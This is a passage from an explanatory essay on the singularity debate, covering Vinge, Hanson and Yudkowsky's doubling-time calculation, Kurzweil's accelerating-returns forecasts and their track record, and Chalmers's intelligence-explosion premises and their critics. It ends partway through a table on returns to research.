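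Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that most people would accept enormous changes over the next billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge supported this with his analogy between evolution, human imagination and faster computer simulation. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two problems. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

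Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's brainpower to show an effect, but would make up most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its current rate, even an economy dominated by computers might double only about every two years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but he was not sure it was as fast as Vinge meant.

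Max More, a leading Extropian, doubted the speed for different reasons and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that the world already had human-level minds, and they had not yet built anything smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and companies.

Vinge answered More by referring back to his analogy with evolution, and added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. When he ranked the possibilities during the debate, he put a very abrupt takeoff first and no singularity second. Hanson eventually gave up trying to get a more precise claim from him, and concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing. This is a little unfair, since Vinge had given a reason, but an analogy with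 evolution can't be used to forecast whether a transition will take a week or a century.

Yudkowsky, a teenager at the time, was the most enthusiastic commentator, and argued that a singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this view, but warned that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

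### How Yudkowsky got a finite date

In *Singularity*, a September message to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1997) wrote that earlier calculations had stopped at the arrival of human-equivalent AI. He continued them and found that AIs would reach infinite speed three years after that arrival. He called that moment of infinite speed the singularity. He also claimed that his generation, which had grown up with computers, would find the idea less frightening.

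He gave the result without the working. A starting figure of 18 months, a common estimate of how long computing speed took to double, reproduces his three years, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. Suppose that human-equivalent computers take over the design of computers and need 18 months to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of design work takes them only 9 months, the next 4.5 and the next 2.25. The total is

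18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 18 × 2 = 36 months.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time it takes | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.25 months | about a day | about 90 seconds |
| Speed afterwards (start = 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

If human-equivalent AI arrived on 1 January 2035, its speed would become infinite on 1 January 2038. The calculation uses the same series as the speed explosion Chalmers later described, but with a shorter first step.

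The first hidden assumption is that, at the start, the machines can do as much design work as the whole computer industry. If they could do only half as much and people did none, every time in the table would double and the date would move to 2041. There would still be a date, so the other assumptions matter more.

**The argument assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work.** If each took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the steps would last 18, 13.5, 10.1 months and so on, for a total of 72 months. If each took twice as much, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, so every doubling would take 18 months and speed would never become infinite. If each took more than twice as much, progress would slow down. Hanson thought the computer industry's record counted against the assumption, because many more people had gone into hardware research without a proportional fall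 in the doubling time. But he had no figures, and asked whether anyone else did.

**The finite date depends on nothing having to wait for the outside world.** Suppose that 3 of the first 18 months go to building and testing the new chips, and that faster thinking can't shorten them. The doublings then take 18, 10.5, 6.75 and 4.9 months, approaching but never reaching 3 months. Infinitely many doublings of at least 3 months each would take forever, so speed would no longer become infinite by a finite date. It would still end up growing sixteenfold every year.

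**The argument assumes there is no physical limit.** If progress stopped after ten doublings, the machines would be about a thousand times faster than at the start, and would have reached that speed in just under three years. The prediction of infinite speed would be wrong, but nearly all of the change would still happen on schedule.

Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the calculation as a forecast. In 1998 Hanson criticized a version from Yudkowsky's website that started with a two-year doubling and so reached infinity after four years. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the same doubling time forever. He thought the real process would be faster, because the calculation left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the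 next. He expected computers to take over more of the creative work, but saw no reason for growth to then become explosive instead of exponential.

### If there is no singularity

Faster hardware does not guarantee better minds. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, said that if programmers could model only the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more computing power would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

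Vinge had considered this kind of failure in 1993. The brain might be far more powerful than most researchers thought, or philosophical critics of machine intelligence such as John Searle might be right. In either case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up", and progress would end in what would probably look like a golden age.

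By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so the twenty doublings in the table above would make computers a million times faster but improve software by only twenty equal steps. Vinge did not claim this was a real law, and he called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

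Vinge returned to the subject in 2007 in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He lists the talk as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He had already used that possibility in his fiction. In the region of space he called the "Slow Zone", technology stops advancing after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on specifying exactly what large systems should do, and kept suffering expensive failures, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, a singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years the best way to describe the most powerful systems might be in terms borrowed from animals. Developers train the language models of the 2020s instead of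 writing out their behaviour line by line, so by Vinge's test a singularity is more likely. But he called the test a guess, and it only concerns whether programmers can get past one obstacle.

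## What did Kurzweil claim, and how have his curves and dates held up?

Ray Kurzweil put a date on the singularity and described life after it, which Vinge had thought nobody could foresee. His inventions included machines that read printed text to blind people. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he set out a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. He developed it in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

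### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes better value, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself grows. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.
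3. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits. Another method then takes over, and growth continues.
4. Technology is a continuation of biological evolution, so the acceleration goes back to the first cells.

His best evidence was the history of computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The 49 machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil wrote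 that it had taken 90 years to produce the first $1,000 computer that could carry out a million instructions per second, and that $1,000 computers were now gaining that much speed every day.

In an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he fitted a formula to these data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives these values:

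| Year | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 0.00001 | about 1 | 2.5 billion | 10^16 | 10^26 |
| Doubling time | 4.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 11 months | 8 months |

Kurzweil also offered a model to explain the curve. It assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that computers add to W in proportion to their power. W then grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to its size. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, W grows double exponentially. W never becomes infinite, unlike the research community in Solomonoff's model. Kurzweil showed that W would become infinite if its growth rate were proportional to its square, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

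The model assumes that every addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. Kurzweil called this conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects. But if good ideas get harder to find, so that power grows only with the square root of knowledge, the same model with constant spending gives linear growth. Kurzweil thought other forecasters were misled by assuming this kind of growth, which he called the "intuitive linear view."

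He also applied the law to progress in general, claiming that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil seems to have applied the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress, as there is for calculations per second.

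The law held up well in genetics. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. The project finished slightly early because sequencing kept getting faster. In nanotechnology, Kurzweil calculated that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, and he expected robots the size of blood cells by 2030.

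His argument about the economy has held up worst. He wrote in 2001 that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble, that growth would continue at a double exponential rate, and that recessions would probably be "shallow and short lived". The recession that began in 2007 was deep and long, and Roodman found that world growth since 1990 had been slower than a model of accelerating growth predicts. The law seems to fit information technologies best, and faster computers don't speed up everything else in proportion.

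### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's power to turn the computing curve into a date for human-level AI. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each brain region does. Simulating every connection in detail would take about 10^19. On his curve, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in about 2023.

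Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power could be badly wrong without much changing the date when computers would match it. He calculated that if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he thought, computers would match it only about 9 years later, and if it were a million times more powerful, 17 years later. This strengthens his argument, but only while the exponential growth continues.

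In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) made a separate argument about software, because hardware alone would not think. Researchers would learn how the brain works and copy its methods. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, by the end of that decade, hence his date of 2029. In a later essay he added that the brain's design could not be too complicated, because the human genome compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes.

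AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that Kurzweil argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but didn't show that it would grow fast enough to be ready by the 2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that understanding would become harder as it advanced.

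The date of 2045 comes from a different calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructed:

- Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each make 10^26 calculations per second.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26.
- The world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.
- So each year's new computers will have a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected a year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. On his figures, they would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he did not think that would be a profound enough change. AI Impacts could not see why the singularity should come at a billion times human capacity rather than at parity. Kurzweil's own formula also doesn't quite give 2045, since it puts capacity at about 24 million times the human level that year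 and reaches a billion in 2049. The date depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose, and he gave no reason to expect anything in particular to happen when computers reached it.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was nearly right for supercomputers. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Cheap machines fell further behind his forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, a graphics card released in January 2023 at $799, does about 4 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is about a two-hundredth of the figure on his curve and roughly what his formula gives for 2016. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, and it nearly disappears if the brain needs only 10^14 calculations per second, the lowest estimate Kurzweil considered reasonable.

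### A gradual ascent

Kurzweil described the singularity as a steep stretch of a smooth curve. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and sixteen years pass between human-level AI and the singularity. Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, begins with a particular machine, and Vinge thought the change might take only a day or two. Yudkowsky objected that machines smarter than people should change the pace of design during Kurzweil's sixteen years.

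Kurzweil's version also differs in that he expected people to merge with the machines. Billions of tiny robots, he thought, would enter the brain through its blood vessels and add new connections. He has said that by 2045 this will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold", which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes in criticizing his confidence. He regarded the resulting civilization as still human, because the machines would derive from human designs. He also thought that people could already say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and that they would understand more as they became smarter.

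This makes Kurzweil's singularity much less threatening than Vinge's, but it also requires the brain robots to arrive at about the same time as human-level AI. If the AI came in 2029 and the robots in 2080, people would spend half a century alongside machines that could outthink them, which is much closer to what Good and Vinge described.

### The chart of shrinking intervals

Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", goes back to the origin of life. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each major event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to follow. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the World Wide Web came only fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

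The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen events that fitted the line. Kurzweil had already defended his choice in the book by plotting fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists showed the same trend, with more scatter.

That is a good answer to the charge that he picked the events himself, but it does not rule out a bias that all the lists share. Suppose someone chooses three events from the last hundred years, three from the nine hundred before that, and three from the nine thousand before that. The gaps between events will shrink about tenfold from one period to the next, whatever happened. People who draw up such lists know and remember recent events better, so they may well choose in a similar way. Some of the acceleration is surely real, because early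 life changed very little for hundreds of millions of years. But the line's straightness may be due more to how people remember history than to the events themselves.

Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When he extended it to 2005, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that the chart would show the singularity happening "now" whenever someone drew it. Kelly's example was Benjamin Franklin, who would have reached the same conclusion if he had drawn the chart in 1800.

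Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that forecasters can extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and that these charts were meant to show only that evolution had accelerated. He is right about the extension, because the present is infinitely far away on a logarithmic axis of years before the present, and extending the line towards it shrinks the intervals between events towards zero. For the same reason, nobody can use the chart "Countdown to Singularity" to predict a future date.

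Kelly's example of Franklin works only if Franklin makes his own list of events. Suppose that major events happened 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before 2000. Measured from 2000, each gap between events is half the earlier event's age, which gives a straight line. Measured from 1800, the first three events are 1,400, 600 and 200 years old, and the gaps after them are 57%, 67% and 100% of those ages, so the line bends and nothing suggests that a singularity is due in 1800. Franklin would have got a straight line only by adding recent events that later historians dropped. If people in every period do that, Kelly is right, and Myers may be right for the same reason.

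Kelly has a stronger objection to the "knee of the curve", the point where growth seems to take off. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching it. An exponential curve has no such point, because the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. Kurzweil agreed that the curve looks the same everywhere but replied that its level still matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. This is a better argument, but it needs a threshold from outside the curve, such as the power of a human brain. The milestone chart therefore doesn't support the dates of 2029 and 2045, which have to be justified by the computing forecasts.

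### S-curves and missing milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis had combined lists of events into 28 major milestones. Kurzweil used them in his book, but Modis thought they were evidence against its argument. Modis and four other members of the editorial board of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* reviewed the book at the journal's request. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) called the book one of the most serious publications on the subject, but faulted it for lacking precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. He believed that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.

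An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. The simplest kind, the logistic curve, falls below the matching exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half. With rough data, nobody can tell the two curves apart until growth is well advanced.

Kurzweil answered with the third step of his law, which holds that each technology follows an S-curve but a new one takes over before growth stops. Modis (2011) replied in *There will be no singularity* that periods of slow growth separate one S-curve from the next. The history of computing supports Kurzweil here, because computing's doubling time shortened across four changes of technology. Some of his other charts do show growth levelling off between technologies, but only briefly.

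Four successful changes don't guarantee a fifth, though. Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon. He also accepted that matter and energy set an ultimate limit on computing, but thought computers would not approach it this century. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how high that limit is, which nobody can determine from the early part of the curve.

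Modis also had a test that didn't depend on computers. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity that a milestone added multiplied by the wait until the next one. A shorter wait therefore meant a bigger jump in complexity. An exponential and a logistic curve fitted these jumps about equally well, except that the exponential was too high for the most recent one. They gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

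| Next milestone | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) is an update Modis prepared for a September 2021 symposium. He reported that none of the five milestones on the exponential schedule had happened, and concluded that complexity had peaked and would soon decline.

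His exponential schedule is more extreme than anything Kurzweil forecast. Each wait between milestones is less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. Kurzweil claimed only that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the last milestone came in 1995 and the next was due in 2009, doubling every decade would put two more in about 2016 and 2021. Three milestones would still be missing, instead of five.

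The count also depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, adds the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers comparable to the internet, and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. AI came fourteen years after the exponential curve's first date and ten years before the logistic curve's. Someone else might have added the smartphone or gene editing. The milestone record is still fairly strong evidence against a runaway, because Modis (2013), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and no reasonable list would include that many. The record is much weaker evidence that change has begun to slow down.

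### How his dated predictions scored

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, counting 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total.

Independent graders were less generous. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, and they rated only about half as true or mostly true. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay sympathetic to Kurzweil, reports that a later assessment produced a significantly lower score, but also that many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020.

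That partly defends his judgement, but it counts against his method. Plenty of people can guess that computers will get smaller or that machines will recognize speech. Kurzweil's distinctive claim was that he could use exponential curves to predict when such things would happen. A prediction that comes true ten years late is also less impressive than it sounds, because a vague enough prediction will usually come true eventually.

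His worst misses tend to involve bodies and everyday habits. He predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred for 2019. In 2001 he expected that by the end of the decade, glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina and computers would disappear as distinct objects. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would have them in five to ten years, which proved wrong. A new drug needs years of trials, and faster computers do little to shorten them.

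Kurzweil was more accurate about the software of AI. In 2001 he thought copying the brain was the most compelling way to build it, but he also suggested training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read "all of the world's literature". That is roughly how developers built the language models of the 2020s, and they made little use of brain scans.

### The 2029 date in 2026

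In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI and still expected people to merge with machines. He has also kept 2045 as his date for the singularity. Keeping the same dates is unusual in AI forecasting. Moravec, for example, moved his date for human-level machines thirty years later.

Many experts thought Kurzweil's date absurdly early when he first gave it. He has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes neuroscientists and AI researchers who considered his timetable highly unrealistic. By 2026 the date no longer looked extreme. Huang said that March that AGI had effectively arrived, three years before Kurzweil's date, and Altman said in July that the singularity itself had begun. Both men run companies that profit from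 excitement about AI, so their statements are better evidence that 2029 has become a respectable date than that it is right.

Whether Kurzweil turns out to be right also depends on which of his claims people hold him to. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that the language model GPT-4.5, when told to play a character, convinced people that it was the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. The bet with Kapor requires much longer interviews, but it now looks winnable. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil has also claimed more than once that AI will match people at everything they do by 2029. That standard is far harder to meet, since it would include nursing and plumbing, and his record suggests that AI could meet it a decade later than he predicted.

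## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Good's 1965 argument needed the unstated premise that better designers keep producing better designers without the gains dying away. Chalmers stated this premise when he rebuilt the argument in 2010, and he asked what could make it false.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. He argued:

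1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast date. The premises also hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

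He gave two arguments for premise 1. The first was that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. He admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard. Language models have since made the premise much easier to believe.

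Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI, because some methods are hard to extend. A more accurate simulation of a brain, for example, is no cleverer than the brain it copies. Chalmers thought machine learning was different, because anyone who had trained a human-level system could then improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. Developers have since extended language models in this way many times.

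Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought the most promising way to oppose the argument was to deny this thesis, because the gains might shrink with each generation.

He defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this example compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis is about a series of machines, each of which must improve on a better machine than the last one did. The example therefore doesn't show that ability grows as fast as the difficulty of the problems.

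The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. If successive machines score 100, 110 and 121, the score rises by 10% each time. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.04 and 2.08, so the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers accepted this and said the argument needs a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also pointed out that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. At 10% per generation, after 49 generations a machine would be a hundred times as intelligent as the first.

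### What could stop it

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, would prevent an explosion even if everyone wanted one. Correlation obstacles would make it uninteresting, because machines might keep improving at programming without getting better at anything else people care about. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, would stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones.

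Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue. Events in 2026 make this more plausible than it sounded in 2010. In September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version was not necessarily something to pursue. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year. But a company that slows down for safety may still fear being overtaken, as Vinge argued in 1993. Chalmers also doubted that anyone could prevent AI+ indefinitely.

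The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. In his reply, he expressed mild disappointment that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis. In one of the more original responses, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked what an explosion would look like from inside. If simulated people and their whole world sped up together, they would notice no acceleration, because their clocks would speed up too. This is a good point about who would experience a singularity, but it doesn't bear on whether one would happen.

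### Is intelligence one thing?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked the idea of general intelligence in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a mind is always specialized for a particular body and environment, so nobody can increase its intelligence in isolation. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, so an isolated machine with a superhuman brain would achieve little. He compared it to people with very high IQs, most of whom do nothing historically important.

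That December, Yudkowsky replied that the theorem is irrelevant because it averages over worlds that are almost all random noise. The actual world has regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them can do well in many environments. People, for example, evolved to live in small bands on the savannah but have walked on the Moon.

Chalmers had already shown in 2010 that the argument need not refer to intelligence. It needs only two abilities, G and H. A system with more of G must be able to build systems with proportionately more of it still. H must be something people care about, and it must rise when G does. G might be skill at programming, and H skill at scientific reasoning. This answers the complaint that intelligence is not one quantity, but the argument then depends heavily on the link between G and H, which could be weak.

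Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues modelled this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They separated the "narrow" capabilities that AI systems use to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. AI systems can improve most easily at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, so they might improve quickly at these but slowly at, say, managing a business. The economists think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, although it could spread. For instance, narrow systems might discover a way for machines to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

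Chollet's point about tools and culture was more convincing in 2017 than it is now, because language models are trained on much of what people have written and can use software tools. His essay also argues, more convincingly, that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps scientists make others, yet it hasn't exploded. He thought scientific progress had been roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

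### Physical limits and the complexity brake

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later studied the brain, compared a self-improving mind to a computer that could design faster computers. He expected such a computer to speed up progress for a while, but physics limits how fast any computer can run, and people would reach the same limits later without it.

This rules out infinite intelligence, which hardly anyone expects, but leaves largely open how far above human intelligence the limit is. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the upper bound, especially as the human brain has to run on little power and fit through the birth canal. Arriving sooner could also matter a great deal, because people who lived through a thousand years of progress in ten would not see it as the same outcome a little early.

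Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an argument in *Technology Review* in 2011 that is more worrying for believers. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. This "complexity brake" slows progress even though knowledge keeps growing. They also doubted that software improved exponentially, as hardware did.

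Kurzweil answered with his argument from the small size of the genome, and added that much of the brain repeats the same wiring, billions of times in the cerebellum. To show that software does improve quickly, he cited a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

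The 43,000-fold gain doesn't refute Allen and Greaves, because it doesn't measure how much work went into the algorithms. The same gain could have occurred even if each improvement had taken researchers twice as much effort as the last, in which case the complexity brake would be real. Settling the argument would require comparing the gain with the effort.

### One machine or a whole economy?

In a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, Hanson accepted that machines would probably speed up growth enormously, but he doubted that one machine would do it alone. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to find a set of tools useful for improving one another. It will keep the best tools for itself, use them to build better ones, and sell almost nothing until it is ready to take over the world. An investor would be right to dismiss this plan, because companies already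 use their own tools to improve their tools, and bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Economies grow because thousands of firms make small discoveries and trade the results, so a firm that cut itself off would have to outdo all the others together.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite itself would differ from any earlier tool because it could improve the intelligence that designs its improvements. A company with better software still relies on human brains, which the software doesn't improve. People's large advantage over chimpanzees comes from a fairly small difference between their brains, and he thought this showed that a few good design changes can matter more than a mass of accumulated knowledge.

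So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about who does the work. AI has advanced through huge spending by several rival companies, which buy chips from others and pay for research partly with revenue from customers. Ghaffary reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Anthropic is one of several companies working towards recursive self-improvement. But Hanson's argument is mostly about whether one project would get far ahead of the others. An intelligence explosion could still happen across a whole industry, and many people would find that just as alarming.

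### Do ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad turned the complaint about effort into a general argument. The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, that this growth will speed up, and that it will cause a break in human history. One of his main reasons for doubting it is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

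His best evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who supplied the figures that Hanson had asked for in 1998. In 2020 they reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in agriculture and medicine. If machines face the same problem, each generation has to do much more work than the last to make an equal improvement.

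Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, an argument that resembles Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already raised the question of which such measure counts as intelligence.

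Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the fullest defence of the argument for an explosion against this kind of objection. He said the key question was what returns a mind gets from "cognitive reinvestment", meaning using its own thinking to make itself larger, faster or better designed. He wanted both sides to plot the returns they expected against investment, and to say what evidence would refute their curve.

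Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring bigger brains if the extra tissue had brought little benefit. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns from bigger brains did not fall steeply on the way from apes to people. This is reasonable evidence about brains, but natural selection favours traits that lead to more children. Larger brains may have done this by helping people outwit each other, which would make their growth weaker evidence about the ability to design minds.

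Yudkowsky also read the history of computer chips differently from Thorstad. The engineers who kept Moore's law going had brains that never got any faster. Yudkowsky argued that if they had been running on the chips they designed, the doublings would have come closer and closer together, because the same number of engineers could have done more and more thinking. In Thorstad's account, the engineers needed more and more colleagues to keep the doublings going, so whether progress would have sped up depends on which effect is larger.

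### The arithmetic of returns

Let S be the performance of AI software, and let C be the total research effort that people and machines have ever put into it. Suppose that

S = C^r.

The exponent r, the return to research, is the number of times performance doubles when total effort doubles. If r = 2, doubling the effort doubles performance twice, or quadruples it. If r = ½, effort has to quadruple for performance to double.

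Now let AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to their performance, so that

dC/dt = S.

Better software does more research, but each doubling of performance also takes more research than the last. To double S, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and the software does that work twice as fast. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

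2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the schedule is:

| Return to research (r) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
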